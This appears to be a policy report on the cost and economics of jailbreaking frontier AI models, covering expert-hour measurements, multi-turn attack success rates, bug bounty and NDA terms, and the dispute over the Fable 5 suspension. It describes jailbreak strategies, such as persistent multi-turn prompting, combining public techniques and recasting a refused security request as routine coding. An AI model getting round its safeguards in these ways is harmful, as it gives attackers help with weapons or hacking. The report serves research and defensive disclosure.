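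The most important limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers excluded methods that adapt to the model's behavior, although they expect such methods to work best against the strongest safeguards. FAR.AI's Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

FAR.AI wants the test to serve as a minimum requirement, which it calls the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that neither the listed techniques nor easily discovered combinations reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. A model that fails has weaknesses that other companies have already addressed with publicly described methods, including classifiers and monitors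 that read the model's reasoning before it replies.

### Expert hours

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures F in working time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after OpenAI released GPT-5, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model, using a public attack it already knew. The newer model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

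Davies attributes the increase to deliberate work by developers, such as adding classifiers and further training. More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a contest that his institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan. Protection also varied by subject and by company. On one model, a jailbreak for biological weapons took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful subjects took about 10 minutes. Breaking the newest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

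At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for an expert's time, F rose from about $33 to $1,400 between the two models. Even the higher figure is a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But few people have the skills of Davies's team, and $200 an hour does not cover the years it takes to acquire them. Someone without those skills might spend far longer or never succeed.

The difference in method also explains why the two organisations can reach opposite results on the same model. In April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 about two months later and found none. OpenAI may have patched the first jailbreak in the meantime. Even without a patch, the results would be compatible, because UK AISI's experts could learn from each failure while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same. For the same reason,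 a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would show that a different, perhaps more skilled, search could succeed, without contradicting FAR.AI's failure to find one.

The reports about Fable 5 are similarly puzzling. According to CNAS, the model card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, records that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Yet when the US government intervened over Amazon's findings, Anthropic spoke only of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

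That phrase described Amazon's technique, not UK AISI's, so it doesn't contradict the model card. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request UK AISI's jailbreak covered, so it's unclear whether the jailbreak was universal. The jailbreak does show that experts could get past at least some of Fable 5's safeguards in hours, even though none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal.

These later cases do not continue the steep rise that Davies described. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are fewer than the seven he reported for an earlier model. But his team had also improved. Davies said that whenever developers made progress, the attackers developed more sophisticated methods. Better safeguards and better attackers could together leave the number of hours unchanged, in which case F would rise for everyone except the experts.

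### The chance that an attempt works

Once an attacker has an approach that sometimes works, his cost depends on how often it works. Cisco tested 15 models from five companies, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could continue after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that persistence raised the success rate from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro and about ninefold, to nearly 25%, on GPT-5.4. On Anthropic's models, the rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

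A conversation costs more than a single prompt, so c rises along with p. On GPT-5.4, the cost per success would still fall by more than two fifths if a conversation cost five times as much as a single prompt. But single prompts broke Amazon's Nova models more often than conversations did. Of all the models, Nova 2 Lite was the least vulnerable to conversations, which succeeded about 8% of the time. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate against it, which had been 88%.

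Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched on 1 December, covers newer models. For 54 models, it estimates the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks the safeguards. Gray Swan also tests models privately for their developers, but says it pays for its public tests itself and has full editorial control over them. The table below includes three models from November 2026, with the average number of attempts per success that each model's estimated rate implies.

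| Model | Chemical: chance per attempt | Attempts per success | Biological: chance per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 71 | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 43 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 18 | 6.2% | 16 |

These percentages understate p for an attacker who already has a good jailbreak, because they average over many attacks, most of which fail. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker without one would still have about an even chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. But 50 requests about chemical weapons would show up in the developer's logs.

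Gray Swan also runs public contests. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and about a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but this does not seem to have helped its model's ranking.

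Attackers can get some harmful answers without a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. F is zero for any prompt that the model answers outright. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the same model, but the two groups used different prompts and may disagree about which questions are dangerous. SecureBio also tested the model before its release, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards since.

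Such changes are common. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes scores that shift from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are adjusting their safeguards. A measured cost can therefore be out of date within days. The measurements are also hard to compare because each organisation defines success in its own way. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

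### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

A patch raises the next F only if it leaves attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to find. Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether repairs do this. One repair removes a twentieth of the vulnerabilities in a program that has 20, but makes little difference to an attacker if the program has 20,000.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that repairs made much difference. He studied how often people found vulnerabilities in software as it aged. He generally chose assumptions that favoured the view that finding vulnerabilities is useful, but still saw no clear evidence that fewer remained to be found.

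Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter were more hopeful in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and traced its vulnerabilities to the versions that introduced them. Reports of vulnerabilities in the oldest code became less frequent. But the decline was slow, and the median vulnerability in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the start of the study period.

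Both results can be right. Rescorla looked for a general trend, while Ozment and Schechter found a decline specifically in code that predated their study, in one carefully maintained system. AI developers rarely keep anything unchanged for that long. They replace their leading models every few months, and each new set of weights can bring new flaws, although developers can reuse their classifiers and training examples.

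A new model version can have fewer flaws in one domain without having fewer in others. In tests by Timm and colleagues, the red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Participants in large contests also keep finding flaws. Gray Swan (2025) reports that in a spring 2025 contest on AI agents, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The success rate was 3.4%, compared with 2.8% in November 2026. The models and tasks were different, so the small fall shows little about safeguards, but attackers had not run out of methods. In another contest, participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. The US standards agency NIST reports that they succeeded at least once against each model.

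Automation may increase the supply further. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had defeated the strongest classifiers then in use, and warned that improving the classifiers might not be enough to stop it.

There is better evidence that developers can eliminate the easiest jailbreaks. In Davies's comparison, UK AISI broke the older model with an attack that was already public. By July 2026, none of the 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues credit this to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. They compared whole models, so their results don't show how much any single patch contributed.

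The hundreds of jailbreaks may exploit only a few separate weaknesses. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds. If so, a few broad patches might stop most of the 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

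Blocking jailbreaks by their exact wording will probably never stop them all, since the 67 techniques alone allow more than 100 million combinations. Blocking whole classes of jailbreaks can remove the ones an unskilled attacker would find first, which raises F for most people, but it has not stopped experts. UK AISI has broken every model it has tested, and Davies thinks developers are still a long way from solving the problem.

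### The weakest model that is good enough

An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If he cares only about the answer, his cost is the lowest F/N + c/p among the models that can give it. Making any other model harder to break doesn't change that cost.

Timm and colleagues estimated that a first universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost about $102 on Grok 4.5, $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 on each of the other two models. Suppose an attacker could get what he needed from any of the four. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, he could still break Grok for $102. If SpaceXAI brought Grok 4.5 up to the level of Fable 5, he would switch to Gemini and pay $307. His cost would rise above $14,200 only after Google had done the same.

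Switching models also has some costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who tries several models may give up, or attract attention, before he finds one he can break. But he may not need to start again with each model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's contests, Zou (2025) estimated that 15% to 50% of attacks on agents also work on other models. A technique that one developer has patched can therefore still work on other developers' models, and the attacker can spread F over several companies' products.

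Which model is weakest can change quickly. In August 2026, the security vendor F5 (2026) ranked the models it had just added by security, with Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, in agreement with FAR.AI. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 third. Grok 4.6 came between the two, and xAI called it the strongest model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous biology tasks. The test came from the biology software company LatchBio, which found no loss of performance on its other biology tests. Improving the weakest model matters more to an attacker than further work on the best-protected one, because it removes the attacker's cheapest option.

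Open models limit how far any such improvement can raise attackers' costs. Downloaded copies stay unpatched, so N can grow indefinitely and F/N falls towards zero, leaving the attacker to pay little more than the cost of running the model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak from social media, written for the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also open. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their own test.

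The effect of a patch thus depends on what the weaker models can do. Where an open model is good enough, as Kimi K2.7 was for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, patching a closed model adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes this comparison in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets the lowest mark for capability if attackers could do as well with existing tools or less guarded models.

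A patch can raise attackers' costs much more when the model has abilities that other models lack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra claims that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If no weaker model can do the same, an attacker who needs that ability has to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and a patch that strengthens them raises the attacker's cost until another model catches up.

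## Who can report a jailbreak, and on what terms?

A developer can start patching a jailbreak from a single working example, and outsiders can supply that example if they have somewhere to send it. Suppose a researcher with no ties to any AI company finds a universal jailbreak that gets a popular model to give detailed help with biological weapons. She wants to tell the developer privately, and to warn its competitors in case their models have the same flaw.

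### The channels

The first difficulty for someone who finds a jailbreak is learning where to report it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The survey covered 12 reporting systems from developers, public databases and security agencies, and only three of them allowed anonymous reports.

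Her options then depend on the company and on the subject of the harmful answers.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may submit | Payment | Confidentiality and publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Agreement covers all findings | Not clearly allowed |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None, with rare exceptions | Public programme | Case by case | – | – |
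| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, in biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Agreement covers even fixed jailbreaks | Only with consent |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber, in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement; may publish after coordinating the timing | Allowed |
| Google | None in its disclosure programme; feedback buttons in products | Any user | None | – | – |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | – | None | – | – |
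| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty; a safety email address | Anyone | None | – | – |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are based on the companies' own pages, except for the terms of the cyber programme, which come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account. The last three rows are also based on that account. A dash means that no such term appears in the source.

OpenAI's main channel for reporting biological jailbreaks is a private bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if OpenAI accepts them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to find a single prompt that, starting from a new chat, produced answers to all five biology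 questions without setting off moderation.

If OpenAI turns her down, the researcher could try the public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March. It covers flaws such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and can be fixed with a discrete step. Its examples of jailbreaks it won't accept are trivial, such as getting the model to use rude language. A weapons jailbreak might therefore qualify, but she can't know that in advance. OpenAI also has a general form for reporting content that breaks its rules.

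Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who is outside the bounty programmes, or who won't agree to permanent silence, has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. This is slightly too strong for OpenAI, which offers these two routes, although neither was designed for universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say the biology bounties cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own pages mention only biology. Someone whose jailbreak works only for chemical weapons may therefore have even fewer options than their account suggests.

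The other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it. Google sent no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

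Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that xAI ignored the report for that reason, since having too few staff to read reports would explain the silence equally well.

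### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Anthropic handles jailbreaks for biology and for hacking in almost opposite ways. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants the harmful biology questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and free access to the latest model with its live classifiers. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which Anthropic alone judges using an internal rubric. The maximum reward has risen since 2024, when Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released.

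Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose the questions, other participants' identities, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit, for as long as it likes.

The cyber programme began when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026. Anthropic said then that it would let security researchers submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne (Quartz, 2026). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing an NDA. Researchers are unpaid, but they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may send the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

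These terms resemble Anthropic's terms for ordinary software vulnerabilities. In its public bug bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings and asks them to coordinate the timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure. After the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic had a strong incentive to show it could handle such reports credibly. The subject matter probably also explains some of the difference. Anthropic argues that finding software vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. A published recipe for a pathogen gives defenders no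 comparable benefit.

That is a good reason to keep the biology questions and answers secret, but a weaker one to keep a technique secret after the developer has blocked it, especially if it also works for hacking requests. A member of the biology programme who found such a technique would face two conflicting sets of rules.

### Why most companies exclude jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in paying for jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI, from developers of large models to makers of coding assistants. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for their reporting policies. They found 168 documents, some little more than an email address.

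The researchers divided each document by subject and classified every passage about AI. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages to check the classification, and their results agreed closely. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies to see when companies began to mention AI.

They found that 96 of the companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Another 40% paid bounties, but many of their policies did not mention AI. Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

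| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to hear about flaws that threatened their customers' data or their own intellectual property. They were less interested in harmful answers, whose victims may have no connection with the company. Content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The 41% figure depends heavily on news coverage, which may exaggerate the share of misinformation.

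Companies give several reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a greater effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five objected that the flaws were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two thought they could not patch the flaws. Google stated in its policy that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may not be feasible. OpenAI similarly argued that safety problems in models are a poor fit for bug bounties because it can't fix them directly.

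Google's first reason makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him, but not when the user wants to build a weapon, because the people at risk are then outside the session. Poor reproducibility is a practical problem, but a programme can set a threshold, as OpenAI did when it required prompt injections to work at least half the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for universal biology jailbreaks even though a complete fix is difficult, presumably because even a partial fix is worth having.

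Developers also have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. If they rewarded each new wording, they would receive thousands of near-copies, and their staff would have to read them all. Both biology bounties avoid this by requiring a single technique that gets the model to answer a whole set of questions.

The study's finding on jailbreaks rests on only 11 mentions, too few to estimate the industry's acceptance rate precisely. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did when it patched a prompt injection flaw. The data also end in August 2025, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme began. However, OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, and its rewards favour conventional security bugs, for which it now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI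 raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### The argument over confidentiality agreements

If OpenAI or Anthropic accepts the researcher into its biology bounty, she must decide whether to sign an agreement that may prevent her from ever discussing the jailbreak in public.

The developers have reasons to ask researchers for an NDA. To prove that a biology jailbreak works, a researcher has to submit answers that would be dangerous if they leaked. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show what the developer's experts consider most harmful. Both companies therefore vet applicants before admitting them, and an NDA gives the companies a legal remedy if someone they admitted publishes the material.

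A technique also needs to be kept confidential until it is fixed, but patches can be narrow, which can make it hard to tell when that has happened. A researcher who publishes as soon as the first developer has patched its own model could also make other companies' models easier to attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm, but they object to confidentiality agreements that continue after a fix and cover everything the researcher has learned. It is unclear whether a researcher bound by such an agreement may tell a second developer that its model has the same flaw, or warn a government. Outsiders can't see how many reports of universal jailbreaks a company has received or how long it took to fix the flaws. The company grades the reports itself and has an interest in playing down their severity.

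The traditional embargo in software security is temporary, and while it lasts the finder can still tell other affected companies privately. When Anthropic reports bugs in other people's software, it aims for the standard 90-day deadline, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The testers in its biology programme have no such deadline. Anthropic could argue that jailbreaks, unlike most software bugs, often have no definite fix, but that would justify a longer embargo, or one that Anthropic could extend by giving reasons, better than it justifies one without an end.

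Strict terms may also reduce the number of reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite users of the technology forum Hacker News who criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one who worked on such problems and was reluctant to sign. A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. The terms plausibly deter some, though, because a researcher's career often depends on publishing, and an unsuccessful participant gets neither money nor a publication. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead, which the agreements are meant to prevent.

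The two authors are parties to this dispute. Barton-Cooper sent the report that xAI left unanswered, and Gleave's FAR.AI both works with developers and publishes research on jailbreaks. Gleave writes that even with FAR.AI, developers dispute the severity of findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. Looser agreements would benefit both men professionally, but their description of the NDAs is accurate where it can be checked, because the wording they quote appears on the companies' pages.

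They propose a narrower agreement that would keep harmful answers and complete prompts permanently confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would meet most of the developers' concerns, since the most dangerous material would stay secret. A general description could still help a skilled attacker rediscover the technique, so the two sides would have to agree on how much detail to allow.

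Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals, and accept reports year-round on many kinds of harm. If the criteria were public, a researcher could judge before signing whether her jailbreak was likely to count.

### The legal risk of testing

A researcher who reports a jailbreak may have broken the developer's rules to find it. She had to ask for forbidden answers, probably many times, and her requests would have resembled an attacker's in the developer's monitoring. The developer can close her account and might sue her for breach of contract. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may also forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary research methods.

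Hacking laws add some uncertainty. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A tester who types prompts into her own account has not broken into a server. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, ruling that people do not exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It is also unclear whether research into a model's harmful answers counts as security research.

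Copyright law is a further concern, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Exemptions allow some security research, and in 2024 researchers asked for a new one to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice in October. The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, which an exemption would not change. The refusal left researchers dependent on the developers' permission, though it did not make jailbreak research illegal.

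A safe harbour would give testers that permission. Longpre and Appel propose that developers publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester has broken them. The longer paper they summarise offers legal wording that companies can adopt. For most testers, a promise not to close their accounts would matter as much as a promise not to sue, because a company can ban them at no expense and a ban ends their research immediately.

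Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. But a safe harbour normally protects only the testing that a policy allows. Most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, so a jailbreak tester can't be sure that a safe harbour in the same policy protects her.

HackerOne's records list its general safe harbour and its AI-specific one separately. In the record for Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which no longer takes reports, the general protection applied and the AI entry was blank. This doesn't show that Anthropic refused the AI protection, or what protection its current programmes give.

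Joining a bounty programme removes much of the risk, because the developer authorises the tests. Anthropic, for example, gives participants a special version of the model and restricts its use to approved testing. Authorisation protects people who apply before they start searching, but it does less for someone who has already found a jailbreak and can't report it without admitting how she found it.

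### One report for every developer

Even with legal protection, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models would have to deal with each company separately. Longpre and Appel proposed two remedies in 2025. The first was a standard flaw report that any developer could use. It would identify the system, explain the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags to help staff set priorities. The second was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to the affected developers, hosting companies and government agencies, and set the publication date.

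FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, implements the standard report and part of the routing. Their survey of existing forms shows why a common one could help. The forms ranged from seven fields (OpenAI's bug bounty) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI). Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, although people who handle reports told the researchers they needed this information to prioritize.

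The researcher would use the tool as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool stops the report and directs her to the appropriate authorities, because merely possessing or sending such material can be a crime.
2. The other two answers determine which questions follow. For an unused weapons jailbreak, the form asks about possible attackers but not about an actual incident.
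3. She identifies the affected models and describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and the full form has up to 30. Optional fields include the steps to reproduce the flaw, how common it is, and a session number that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs.
4. She states whether she plans to publish, and when.
5. The tool produces a report that both people and computers can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, databases and coordinators.

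The tool suggests recipients based on the user's answers. It can report security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC in a format that fits the centre's existing process, so that CERT/CC can contact several developers about the same flaw. By default it keeps no copy on its own servers. A central store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while designing the tool. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous, and wanted an "unknown" option in some fields and a way to explain the files they uploaded. The designers changed the form accordingly.

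These sessions tested whether people could fill in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but a developer can still ignore them. The tool also doesn't override an NDA, so a member of Anthropic's biology programme who used it to send a jailbreak to CERT/CC without permission would apparently break her agreement.

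Sending a complete biological jailbreak to many recipients would risk a leak. A human coordinator could instead tell every affected developer that a flaw exists and give the prompt only to the staff who need it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to handle jailbreak reports. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade the reports by a common standard, and notify affected developers and governments at the same time. Outside specialists would judge whether the answers each jailbreak produced were accurate and dangerous. After a limited embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed.

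CERT/CC already does some of this work for software. A clearinghouse for weapons jailbreaks would also need biologists and chemists, secure storage, and enough independence to grade the companies that paid for it. Developers would also have to change their NDAs so that testers in their bounty programs could report to the clearinghouse without asking them for permission.

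## How is the severity of a jailbreak graded, and what happened when no scale existed?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to grade every jailbreak by a common standard. Developers and governments had not agreed on one in June 2026, when a dispute over the severity of a single jailbreak kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since drafted scales for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking.

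### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Investor and Informant*, the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Three days after the release, the government restricted both models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
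| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, by 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
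| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic. AI Central reports the call and the time of the order, and Fortune (2026) gives the number of organisations that got Mythos 5 back.

The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that American export rules treat giving technology to a non-citizen as an export wherever that person is, so Anthropic's foreign employees could not have worked on the models. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

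### Four accounts of one report

Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the researchers' paper privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused when asked outright for a security review but cooperated with an everyday programming request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

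Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. She called it the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and said that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing code. Kahn gives the opposing argument that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for them.

Anthropic agreed that the work was routine and defensive. It added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentioned only scripts that tested repairs. These may be the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to attack the program before and after it. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

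The vulnerabilities in Amazon's examples were already public or had been planted deliberately, and less capable models could find them too. This is good evidence that the examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on other code. Because these vulnerabilities were easy to find, they can't show how well the strongest model would have done on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

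The government took the finding more seriously. According to CNAS, the administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) covers a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that officials had warned Anthropic and the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak wasn't serious. James also mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If that influenced the order, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for it.

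CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying that only "verbal evidence" supported the claim. This is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's post, which implies that Anthropic had the written paper before the order came. The company may have meant that the government itself had shown it nothing in writing.

Amazon's role is less clear. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was Jassy who alerted Bessent. Kahn wrote in mid-June that nobody outside knew why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, but it also sells competing ones, according to AI Central. These ties gave Amazon reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it, so they don't establish its motive. At least five other companies contacted officials on 11 and 12 June, and CNAS writes that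 researchers at several of them had also jailbroken the model. What those researchers found remains unclear.

The accounts agree that Fable 5 did security work for Amazon's researchers after refusing a more direct request. They disagree about whether that was a jailbreak, how much it would help an attacker, and whether Anthropic refused to act. Apparently, neither Amazon's paper nor any technical analysis behind the government's order has ever been published. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

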